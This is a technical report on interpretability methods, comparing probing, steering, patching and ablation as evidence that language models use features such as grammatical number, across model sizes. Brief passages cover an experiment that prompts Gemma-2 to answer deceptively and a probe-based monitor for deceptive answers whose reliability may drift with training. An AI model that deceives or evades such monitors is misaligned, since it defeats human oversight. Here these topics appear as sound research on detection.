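# Probing and ablation: when evidence that a language model uses a feature holds across model sizes

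## Probes, ablations and what each can show

Probing and ablation are two methods in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by its internal computations. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some property of the input from the network's internal numbers. In an ablation, researchers delete or replace some of those numbers while the network runs and record how the output changes. Probing studies, which were common between 2016 and 2019, found many properties that a classifier can recover from a language model. A classifier's success does not show that the model uses the property, and a finding about use in one model may not hold in a model ten times larger.

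### How a transformer produces an answer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions. For each position, a head computes weights over the positions it can draw on and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the vector at that position. Each layer also contains an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately.

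Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the vector at a position. They add to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the vector after layer ℓ as the starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have added, leaving out a rescaling step for simplicity:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k)$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and the vector at a given layer and position an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the position of the missing word into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then converts the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can subtract one head's contribution and run the later layers on the rest.

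A single number in an activation rarely has one clear meaning, since the same neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are unit vectors *b* in the space of activations along which a property may vary. The dot product *h · b* gives the position of an activation *h* along the direction, and might be positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. A feature is a property that researchers take the activations to represent, for instance by such a direction. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires a feature both to predict a concept and to causally affect its expression. The looser definition is more useful here because an ablation has to establish the causal effect.

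Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without labels supplied by the researcher. It is a second network that approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, *h ≈ Dz*, where *D* holds the directions and *z* holds their weights, most of which are zero. In its standard form, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of *z*. Researchers usually name each direction afterwards by looking at the texts on which its weight is largest. The name summarises when the direction is active, and its effect on the model's output still has to be tested.

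### Four claims about one example

After the prompt "The keys on the cabinet", the verb should be "are", even though the nearest noun is singular. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) use this prompt and its counterpart, "The key on the cabinet". They score a model by the probability it gives to verbs that agree with the subject minus the probability it gives to verbs that do not. A researcher might claim that grammatical number can be read from the model's activations, that changing it there changes the verb, that the model fails without it, or that the model normally relies on it. The usual methods give stronger evidence for some of these claims than for others.

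| Method | What the researcher does | Claim it bears on | What a positive result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Trains a classifier to predict singular or plural from activations | Number is readable | Whether any later computation depends on it |
| Steering | Adds a multiple of the number direction while the model runs | Changing number changes the verb | Whether the model itself ever produces such activations |
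| Patching | Copies an activation from the run on "key" into the run on "keys" | Changing number changes the verb | Whether the copied activation differed in more than number |
| Ablation | Deletes or replaces the part of the activation that carries number | The model fails without number | Whether the deletion damaged something else |

Most of the early evidence on grammatical number comes from BERT, a 12-layer transformer that fills in masked words. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) found that linear probes removed nearly all uncertainty about the number of visible nouns and verbs at every layer. A masked verb's position starts with no information about number, because its input is a blank, but number became readable there over roughly the first seven layers. This indicates that the information travels from noun to verb. A model cannot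 use information that its activations lack, so a probe can test whether a precondition for use is met. A failed linear probe is weaker evidence that the information is absent, since it may be present in a non-linear form. The paper calls an encoding "functional" if the model relies on it and "spurious" if only the probe does.

Changing a feature is a stronger test of whether a model uses it than probing alone. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes an early case from 2018, in which Giulianelli and colleagues trained a probe for grammatical number on an LSTM, an older type of language model. They then adjusted the activations so that the probe's prediction moved towards the correct number, and the model chose the correct verb form more often.

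Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, went further and tried to reverse the verb in BERT. They found up to eight perpendicular directions *b₁ … bₖ* that separate singular from plural, in a space of 768 dimensions, and edited each activation as follows:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} (h \cdot b_j)\, b_j$$

With α = 1, the edit sets the number coordinates to zero, which is an ablation. If this removes the number information, the model has to guess between "is" and "are", and accuracy should fall to about 50%. With α = 2, the edit reverses the sign of each coordinate. If the activation then carries the opposite number, accuracy should fall to about 0%. Editing all positions at layer 8 took BERT from 91.7% correct to 84.6% incorrect, whereas the largest effect in a comparable earlier study was at most 35 percentage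 points. However, these figures come from α = 5, which multiplies each coordinate by −4, well beyond a simple sign reversal. Smaller values of α gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

To test whether the model fails without grammatical number, Lasri and colleagues trained a probe, deleted its direction, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could recover number. Deleting number at the noun hurt verb agreement only up to layer 8, and deleting it at the masked verb hurt only after layer 9, which fits a transfer from noun to verb in between. The damage also depended on which directions were deleted, since deleting the ones that carry number for verbs did no harm at the noun's position. Much of the information takes an indirect route, since cutting the verb's direct attention to the noun lowered accuracy by about 10%, while cutting every word's attention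 to the noun lowered it by up to about 40%.

No single method establishes that the model normally relies on the feature, and whether it does can vary between sentences. Hao and Linzen compared sentences such as "The author that the teachers admire is happy", where only "author" shows that the subject is singular, with sentences such as "The author that admires the teachers is happy", where "admires" shows it too. Editing only the subject's position, at any of layers 0 to 6, brought accuracy close to zero in the first kind of sentence but had no effect in the second. BERT therefore relies on the number stored at the subject in some sentences but not in others, and a claim that it does so needs to specify which sentences it covers.

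In this report, a feature is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails when the feature's information is unavailable. It is sufficient if setting it to another value changes the behaviour to match that value. For example, setting the number of "keys" to singular makes the model produce "is". The model causally uses the feature if its own computation of the behaviour depends on the feature over a stated set of inputs. Researchers who study circuits (subsets of a model's components and connections that they claim carry out a task) define sufficiency differently. Barez and colleagues explain that a circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour while every connection outside it carries activations from another input.

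### Why prediction does not establish use

A small causal diagram shows how a probe can succeed on an activation that has no effect on the model's output. Let *N* be the grammatical number of the subject, +1 for plural and −1 for singular. Let *A* and *B* be the coordinates of the model's activation along two directions, and let *Y* be the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is".

```
N ──> A
N ──> B ──> Y
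```

Suppose that *A = N*, *B = N* and *Y = B*, where *N* is the subject's number and *Y* is the verb's. Across any set of sentences, *A* predicts both the subject's number and the verb's perfectly. But reversing *A* doesn't change *Y*, while reversing *B* does, because *A* and *Y* go together only through their shared dependence on *N*. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same point about refusals in *Position*, where they note that an activation may predict that a model will refuse a request because some earlier concept drives both. They use a ladder of three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which evidence at one level does not support a claim at the next. The levels are association (does *A* go with *Y*?), intervention (does changing *A* change *Y*?) and counterfactuals (for this very input, would changing *A* have changed *Y*?).

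Interventions can mislead too, because the same coordinate can look irrelevant or decisive depending on the size of the edit and on the measure. Suppose the diagram's output is instead *Y = A + B*, so that the model uses both coordinates. Setting *A* to zero halves *Y* but leaves the right verb ahead, so a researcher who counts correct answers will conclude that *A* is not necessary. Reversing the sign of *A* produces a tie. The wrong verb wins only under a larger edit, such as Hao and Linzen's strongest, which sends *A* to −4*N*.

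Now let *Y = G × B*, where *G* equals 1 for every sentence. Setting *G* to zero reduces the model to guessing, although *G* carries no information about number. An ablation that hurts performance shows that something in the model depended on the deleted part. To tie the damage to number, the researcher also has to show that the part carries information about number and that an equally large edit elsewhere does less harm. The usual comparison is a matched random control, which applies the same intervention to the same count of random directions, units or heads of comparable size. Hao and Linzen ran a check of this type for side effects. Editing words other than nouns and verbs along the number directions did not worsen BERT's predictions of those words, while editing them along eight random directions multiplied perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 52.8 on average. The number directions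 are therefore selective, though this check did not measure the effect on the verb.

Published work often overlooks these distinctions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. The papers tended to treat a score, such as the size of an ablation effect, as causal support in itself. A second audit, in which two human coders reviewed 30 papers, found a similar pattern, although some of the exact counts depended on the coding rules. Lin and Liu selected the ten papers deliberately, so the first audit doesn't measure how common the problem is across the field.

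### Replication and model families

Suppose a researcher has shown that a model with 160 million parameters uses a certain head to choose "are". The finding could replicate in a larger model in three senses. Component replication means finding the same part there. Role replication means finding a part with the same function anywhere in the larger model. Effect replication means that the ablation changes the behaviour by a similar amount.

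Component replication makes sense between two snapshots of one model. It barely applies between sizes, because the tenth head of the sixth layer in one model has no natural counterpart in a model with more layers and heads. Researchers who look for a counterpart end up matching components by what they do. Tigges and colleagues found that even within one model, different heads may take over a function during training while the overall algorithm stays the same. They also found that similar types of head tend to recur across model sizes.

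A component can also keep its role across models while its effect on performance reverses. One task used by Tigges and colleagues gives the model "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and checks whether it prefers "Mary". Copy suppression heads, which lower the probability of names that have already appeared, hurt performance in the model where researchers first mapped this task. In the models that Tigges and colleagues studied, heads of the same type helped because they lowered the probability of the wrong name. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where models arrive at the same algorithms but encode them differently, from strong universality, where the representations themselves converge. They judge the weak form better supported. Neither form implies that an ablation will have the same effect in different models.

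To study the effect of size, a researcher needs models that differ in as little else as possible. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced such a family, with eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained once on the Pile, a large text collection, and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Within each set, the models were trained on the same data in the same order, with the same tokenizer, batch size and total of about 300 billion tokens. A difference between two models in the same set is therefore unlikely to come from different training text, which nobody can rule out when comparing models from different companies. The researchers also released 154 snapshots of each model taken during training. Tigges and colleagues add that all but the smallest models tend to reach the same final performance on their simple tasks, so ablations on those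 tasks start from a similar baseline.

Other properties change along with size. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of layers rises from 6 to 36, the width of the residual stream rises from 512 to 5,120, and the learning rate falls to about an eighth. Layers and heads don't always increase with size. The 1-billion-parameter model has 16 layers of 8 heads, while the smaller 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers of 16. Ablating one head removes 1 of 48 in the smallest model and 1 of 1,440 in the largest, so the same ablation differs in extent across models. Because all the models trained on the same number of tokens, the small ones saw far more data for their size, with roughly 4,300 tokens per parameter in the smallest model and about 25 in the largest.

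Pythia has only one training run for each size and data set, so a difference between two of its models might come from their random starting weights. The MultiBERTs are 25 versions of BERT that have the same size but different random starts, so researchers can use them to test whether a result holds across training runs. Hao and Linzen repeated their experiment on these models and got similar results. This supports their finding about grammatical number across training runs at one size, but it isn't evidence about other sizes.

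## Why a feature that matches a label may go unused

Most claims that a model uses a feature begin with a score for how well a direction or unit matches a label. To find out whether such a claim holds in a larger model, a researcher first needs to understand what the score showed about the original model.

### Scoring the match

The standard probe is logistic regression. Given an activation *h* and a label *y* that is 1 for plural and 0 for singular, the probe computes

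$$P(y=1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training chooses the weights *w* and the offset *b* that make the correct labels most probable. The feature's direction is *w* scaled to unit length. Accuracy on new examples can make a probe look better than it is when one label is common. If 90% of the sentences are plural, a probe that always answers "plural" is 90% accurate. Many papers therefore report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

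A simpler method subtracts the mean activation of the negative examples from the mean of the positive ones, which can give a different direction from the probe's. Suppose one coordinate of the activation equals *N + U* and another equals *U*, where *N* is grammatical number and *U* is unrelated noise. A logistic probe will put a positive weight on the first coordinate and a negative weight on the second, because subtracting the second from the first cancels the noise. The second coordinate carries no information about number by itself, so the difference in means gives it a weight of about zero. A large probe weight on a coordinate is therefore poor evidence that the coordinate itself carries information about the label.

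Researchers can score each unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) separately. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) ranked SAE units in layer 9 of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on sentences like the one about John and Mary. Each unit's score was the gap between its activation when a particular name was the right answer and its activation otherwise. The ten most selective units had gaps of 28 to 48.

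A high score on held-out data shows that the label is readable in data of that type, but it is weaker evidence for any particular direction, because many directions may separate the classes equally well. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty on large weights in a logistic probe for whether a statement is true. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the SAE units that mattered most to the probe changed. The top 30 units with no penalty and the top 30 with the strongest penalty had only 7% of their combined units in common.

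A probe can also score high when the model doesn't use the feature. The probe may have learned the task on its own, the label may correlate with some other property, or later layers may not use information that is present.

### Control tasks

A probe with enough capacity can memorise a label for each word it can identify, and its accuracy then reflects its own training more than anything the model computed. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure this. It studies part-of-speech tagging, which assigns one of 45 tags to each word, using ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs instead of transformer layers. The control task gives each distinct word a random tag that stays the same in every sentence. The model can't have learned these tags from text, so a probe succeeds only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. The proposed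 measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe, a gain its ability to memorise could easily explain. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity, but a much smaller hidden layer did. Selectivity also affects the conclusion about which ELMo layer better represents parts of speech. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read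 from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

Critics agreed that a baseline was needed but objected to this one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has a single tag in the control task, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation, which resembles no real linguistic task. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, but another test in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. Activations do carry word identity, which is all the control task needs from them. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different score, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone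 who already has the activations. The score also counts the bits a complicated probe adds, so the researcher does not need to tune the probe's size.

All of these measures separate what the activations contribute from what the probe contributes. None of them involves the layers after the one probed, so even a perfectly selective probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

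### Labels that go along with something else

Control tasks can also expose a confound if the researcher knows what to look for. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gave every activation at a position the same random label, and the other shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled version, so they were using information besides position. The average margin was 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

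Negation causes a similar problem for truth probes. If most of the false statements in a data set contain "not", a probe can separate true from false by detecting "not". Tiwari and colleagues took their truth direction from earlier work, which addressed this problem by fitting truth and negation together and keeping only the part that corresponds to truth.

Researchers can't list every confound, so they also need data on which the suspected shortcut fails. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan et al., 2026), a paper on the scientific study of training, cites work on BERT in which neurons and directions appeared to encode simple concepts only because the texts covered a narrow range. It recommends testing an interpretation on shifted data where the supposed mechanism still holds but competing explanations fail. For example, a probe for grammatical number that has learned to detect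 a final "s" would fail on "children".

### Selective units and the damage from removing them

Suppose that the label is readable and no confound explains it. The model may still not depend on the units that match the label best. The classic evidence comes from image classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, scored each unit by how strongly it prefers one class of image:

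$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_−max is its mean activation on all the other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one scores 1. The researchers then set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's error grew.

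In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. In an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. Most of that correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Selective units showed no sign of mattering more in a 50-layer network for the larger ImageNet collection. The results looked similar when the researchers replaced selectivity with mutual information, which can also be high for a unit that carries information about several classes. The researchers tested only selectivity for whole classes and warned that the finding might not extend to simpler features.

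Follow-up studies had mixed results, which Leavitt and Morcos (2020) summarize in *Selectivity considered harmful*. One group confirmed the result for single units but found selectivity beneficial when they removed many units together. Removing one unit does little if others carry the same information. Another group found that removing a selective unit lowered accuracy on particular classes and raised it on others, so overall accuracy barely changed. In language models, Dalvi and colleagues (2019) found that removing units selective for linguistic features did more harm than removing less selective ones, the opposite of the 2018 result.

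Leavitt and Morcos trained new networks instead of ablating units in existing ones. They added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised selectivity. Penalising selectivity raised test accuracy by more than 2% in one network. In another, it reduced average selectivity by a factor of about 20, and accuracy fell by about 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. These results show that a network can learn the task without selective units. But the penalty may have led these networks to learn a different solution, so an ordinary network may still use the selective units it has.

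Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied when class-selective units matter in a 50-layer ImageNet network. Selectivity rose sharply during the first few passes through the data, then fell in the early and middle layers. Removing selective units from those layers did more damage early in training than later, but removing random units did even more damage throughout. In the last layers, removing selective units did more damage than removing random ones at every stage of training. Biderman, Khan and colleagues describe selective neurons as a leftover from early training, which fits the early and middle layers but not the last ones.

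Measurement noise may also have weakened some of the correlations. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) scored the importance of neurons in language models on two halves of the same data. The rank agreement between the halves was 0.059 for single neurons and 0.781 for groups of 100 neurons, where 0 is chance. If single-unit scores were equally noisy in the image networks, a real link between selectivity and importance could have looked like a correlation near zero, though noise alone would not explain a correlation of −0.428.

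Ablation has also produced positive results in language models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) identified units involved in grammatical agreement. Removing them, 0.5% of all units, changed performance on a grammar benchmark by 5.34% on average, compared with 0.97% for the same number of random units. At 5% of units, the changes were 15.17% and 12.72%, so the general damage from a large ablation can hide most of the effect specific to the chosen units. A small ablation can miss a feature's effect because other units still carry the feature. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), removing a single readable unit had almost no effect on next-token predictions, which the paper attributes to this redundancy. It recommends removing the feature's direction instead, which removes the feature from all the units at once.

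### Sparse features under ablation

Amnesic probing removes the information a probe finds and measures how much the model's performance drops. By 2021 it had shown that a probe's accuracy need not track how much the model relies on that information. Tiwari and colleagues repeated the comparison for sparse autoencoder (SAE) units. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, factual statements and an instruction to answer deceptively, then measured the logit for "True" minus the logit for "False". Their truth direction *w*, taken from layer 20, separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98.

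They ranked the 16,384 units of an SAE in two ways. One ranking used |*w · dᵢ*|, the alignment between the probe and the unit's direction *dᵢ*. The other used the gradient, which estimates how much a small change in the unit's activation would change the model's preference for "True". The two top-100 lists had 12 units in common, compared with 0.61 expected by chance. The researchers then removed sets of units by subtracting their contributions, with *fᵢ* as the activation of unit *i*:

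$$\tilde{h} = h - \sum_{i \in S} f_i\, d_i$$

An answer counts as flipped if the model switches from preferring "True" to preferring "False", or the reverse. The table gives averages over five runs for sets of 16 units.

| Units removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings ("shared") | 12.1% | 0.049 |
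| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the units most aligned with the probe changed its reading over three times as much as removing the shared units did, but flipped half as many answers. The size of the edit doesn't explain this, because removing the aligned units took away more of the activation's length (13.9%, compared with 5.7% for the shared units). Part of the explanation is that the probe's reading is approximately the sum of *fᵢ (w · dᵢ)*, while the alignment ranking leaves out *fᵢ*, the unit's activation, so a highly ranked unit may rarely be active. When the selection took activation into account, only 3 of the 16 most aligned units remained in the set, and removing the new set flipped almost three times as many answers.

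Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction captured something that the model's answers depend on. But it would have been a mistake to infer from the probe's weights which units were responsible.

Some of the contrast is less sharp than the abstract suggests. Its highest flip rate, 27%, comes from removing 54 shared units. When the researchers built the rankings on half of the statements and tested on the other half, removing shared units flipped 12.2% of answers, and removing units that only the probe ranked highly flipped 8.5%. The test also favored the shared set, because its gradient ranking used the same "True"-minus-"False" measure as the test, although the gradient ranking did poorly alone. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. The experiment therefore links the units to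 the choice between two words but doesn't show that they carry out deception. It also covers only one model, one layer and one SAE.

In the GPT-2 study, removing a single name-selective unit lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 when the unit's preferred name was the right answer, and had almost no effect otherwise. After the top five units were removed together, the model still answered 98.4% of prompts correctly. *From Correlation to Cause* concludes that the units contribute to the answer but are not necessary for it.

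The choice of ranking matters across models as well. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) ablated neurons selective for Chinese in 17 models, and this hurt Chinese significantly more than English in every model. It ranked the neurons by gradient times activation, which already estimates causal importance. When neurons were ranked by how strongly they fire for a language instead, most models still showed some structure specific to a language, but the language and the strength of the effect changed.

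Reliable activity across settings is also not enough to show that a model uses a feature. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, looked for SAE units that start a translation in Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (4 billion). They kept units that were strongly active at the relevant points of the prompt and whose removal shifted later activations in a consistent direction. In each model, 22 units met these criteria in all four language combinations. If a unit starts translation, doubling its activation should improve translations and setting it to zero should worsen them.

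In each model, one unit clearly improved translation when its activation was doubled and worsened it when removed. In Gemma 2, doubling unit 5717 in layer 10 raised COMET, a standard score of translation quality, by 2.33 to 5.22 points, and removing it lowered the score by 0.49 to 5.85. Doubling helped in all 23 language combinations that the researchers tried. In Gemma 3, the corresponding unit passed both tests in all but one combination. The finding that only one unit did both is more certain for Gemma 2, however. In Gemma 3, six other units also changed the score in the expected direction on both tests in all four original settings, usually with smaller effects, so the count depends on how large an effect is required. The doubling test also ruled out unit 273 in layer 12 of Gemma 3. Removing that unit lowered the score by 10 to 20 points, far more than removing the successful unit, so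 ablation alone would have made it look like the most important translation unit in the model, but doubling it made translations worse too.

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a different type of alignment, between two runs of the same model. Five models answered questions from four data sets both directly and after writing out their reasoning. The researchers passed both runs through the same SAE, measured how similar the active units were, and then removed the units active in both. This lowered the probability of the answer, while removing equally many random units from outside the overlap did almost nothing. But similarity only weakly predicted the size of the effect. About 54% of the cases with above-median similarity had an above-median effect, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Removing the most active units had a slightly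 larger effect than removing the shared ones, so activation strength may explain much of the shared units' importance.

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) studied information that different models share. They trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer a question correctly, then applied the probe to another model. Across 14 models, it was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that predict correctness changed only 1.5% of the models' answers. Usama and Chang caution that this test had little statistical power, because only 5 of the 800 problems were solved by all 14 models. If the test used only those five, it covered 70 answers, and about one changed. On the 224 problems that at least ten models solved, removing the directions changed 5.5% of answers.

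These results are weak evidence that models in general ignore information that a probe can read. The shared signal was faint, and a model has no obvious need for an estimate of its own success to answer a question. We would therefore expect low flip rates here even from a model that uses most of what a probe can read.

### What probing is still good for

Probing takes far less compute than ablation. Tiwari and colleagues had 1,600 statements and 16,384 SAE units. Running the model once per statement gives all the activations a probe needs, but ablating each unit separately on every statement would take about 26 million runs, so researchers need some way to choose which units to ablate.

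Probes and activity scores find good candidates. The units that Tiwari and colleagues chose by combining the probe with activation strength flipped about 20 times as many answers as random units. For Gemma 2, the search by Nguyen and colleagues reduced several hundred thousand SAE units to a list short enough to test by hand. The list contained 21 weak or inconsistent candidates and the one that worked. The researchers also tested 20 units that had passed the screen for English-to-Chinese translation but not in all four settings, and none had a comparable effect. A screen can be wrong about most of its candidates and still be useful, as long as the candidates are then tested by intervention.

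Some applications don't require the model to use the feature. A monitor that flags deceptive answers works if a direction in the activations indicates deception, even if the model never uses that direction. The direction must still match the label on the inputs the monitor receives in practice, so the confounds matter as much as they do for a causal claim. An unused direction may also be less dependable after further training, because training can change it without affecting the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect. Someone who wants to change the behaviour by deleting or steering the direction needs evidence from an intervention.

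## What an ablation puts in place of the removed activation

Later layers take a vector of fixed length as input, so a researcher who ablates a head's output has to replace it with another value, such as zero. The damage then depends on both the information the model lost and the value it received instead.

### The usual replacements

Let *h(x)* be the activation of the ablated part on prompt *x*. While the model runs on *x*, the researcher overwrites *h(x)* with one of the following values.

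| Ablation | Value that replaces *h(x)* |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | *μ*, the average of *h(x′)* over a reference set of prompts |
| Resample | *h(x′)*, where *x′* is another prompt drawn at random |
| Counterfactual | *h(π(x))*, where *π(x)* is the same prompt with only the relevant information changed |
| Optimal | *a\**, the constant that changes the model's outputs least |

Replacing an activation with one from a well-chosen second prompt narrows down which information the model needs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". An activation from this run may encode the landmark, the language of the text and the fact that the sentence states a location. Zeroing the activation damages the prediction if later layers need any of these. Replacing it with the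 activation from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, so any damage comes from that change.

Mean and resample ablation can disagree even when they draw on the same prompts. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how later layers respond to ablations, explains that mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resampling averages the effects of many different insertions. Suppose a head outputs 3 on half of the prompts and −3 on the other half, and the next layer uses only the square of that output. Mean ablation inserts 0, which the head never outputs, and changes the square from 9 to 0. Resampling inserts either 3 or −3, so the square stays at 9.

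### One component, three effect sizes

Take "The keys on the cabinet" again. Suppose that one component's activation is a single number *a*, and that the component adds 0.5*a* to the logit difference, which is the logit for "are" minus the logit for "is". Suppose also that *a* is 5 on this prompt, 3 on the opposite prompt, "The key on the cabinet", and 4 on average over an equal mix of the two. The rest of the model adds −2 to the logit difference on both prompts. The logit difference is then 0.5 for "keys", which favours "are", and −0.5 for "key", which favours "is".

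| Ablation on "keys" | Value of *a* | Logit difference | Cost | What the cost measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.5 | – | – |
| Zero | 0 | −2.0 | 2.5 | Everything the component adds, including what it adds on every prompt |
| Mean | 4 | 0.0 | 0.5 | What this prompt adds beyond the average prompt |
| Resample from "key" | 3 | −0.5 | 1.0 | The difference between the plural and the singular prompt |

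All three effects are correct, but only the last two concern grammatical number. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which ablates attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into a reference mean and a deviation from it. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. In the example, the mean accounts for 2.0 of the 2.5 and the deviation for 0.5. The paper therefore treats a large zero-ablation effect only as evidence that removing the head completely hurts the model's performance.

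The logit differences follow the same pattern. Mean ablation produces a tie, as expected of a model that has lost the subject's number. Resampling produces exactly the value for "key". Zeroing produces −2, four times as far towards "is" as a real singular subject. It also produces −2 on the prompt with "key", where it widens the correct answer's margin by 1.5. A researcher who tested only plural prompts would therefore conclude that the component is vital, while one who tested only singular prompts would conclude that it does harm. Averaged over both prompts, zeroing reduces the correct answer's margin by 0.5, the same as mean ablation, but the constant part of its effect cancels only because the example is linear and the prompts are balanced.

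The result of mean ablation depends on the reference set. If the researcher averages over plural prompts only, the mean is 5, so the ablation replaces 5 with 5 and has no effect.

### The case against zero

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways ablation does damage. Deletion removes information about the prompt. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes later layers process the prompt as if it were a different one or puts them in a state that never arose in training. The −2 in the example is spoofing because it gives later layers a stronger singular signal than any real prompt produces.

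Heimersheim and Nanda note that zero has no special meaning for an activation and consider the mean only slightly more principled. According to *The Hydra Effect*, zero usually lies outside a network's normal range unless training included some form of layer dropout, which skips layers at random. The mean may also be a value that never occurs, as with the head that outputs 3 or −3. A resampled activation is a value that does occur, but it may contradict the information other components carry about the current prompt.

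Li and Janson propose optimal ablation to keep spoofing as small as possible. It uses the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}(M(x;a),\, M(x))\big]$$

where *M(x)* is the model's normal output, *M(x; a)* is its output with the constant *a* inserted, and the loss *L* measures how far apart they are. The researchers find *a\** by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average. A random replacement does the average damage of the constants it draws from, and that average can't be lower than the damage of the best constant.

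Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, with prompts like the one about John and Mary. For the median head or MLP, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. All four replacements remove all information about the prompt, so Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from the other three to spoofing. Optimal ablation's ranking of components was also the closest to counterfactual ablation's, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zeroing.

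The argument holds if the researcher wants to know how well the model could do without the component's information about the prompt. Someone who plans to delete a head to make the model smaller needs the zero-ablation figure, unless they replace the head with a constant. The optimal constant also depends on the mix of prompts. In the linear example, it equals the mean if the loss is squared error. With nine plural prompts for every singular one, it rises to 4.8, and ablation then worsens the result on a plural prompt by only 0.1.

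### Removing a direction or a sparse unit

To ablate a direction *w* of unit length, a researcher subtracts the activation's component along it:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot w)\,w$$

This is Hao and Linzen's edit with α = 1, for a single direction. If *w* is a probe's weight vector of length 2 and isn't rescaled to length 1, the formula subtracts four times the correct amount, and the coordinate changes from 5 to −15 instead of 0.

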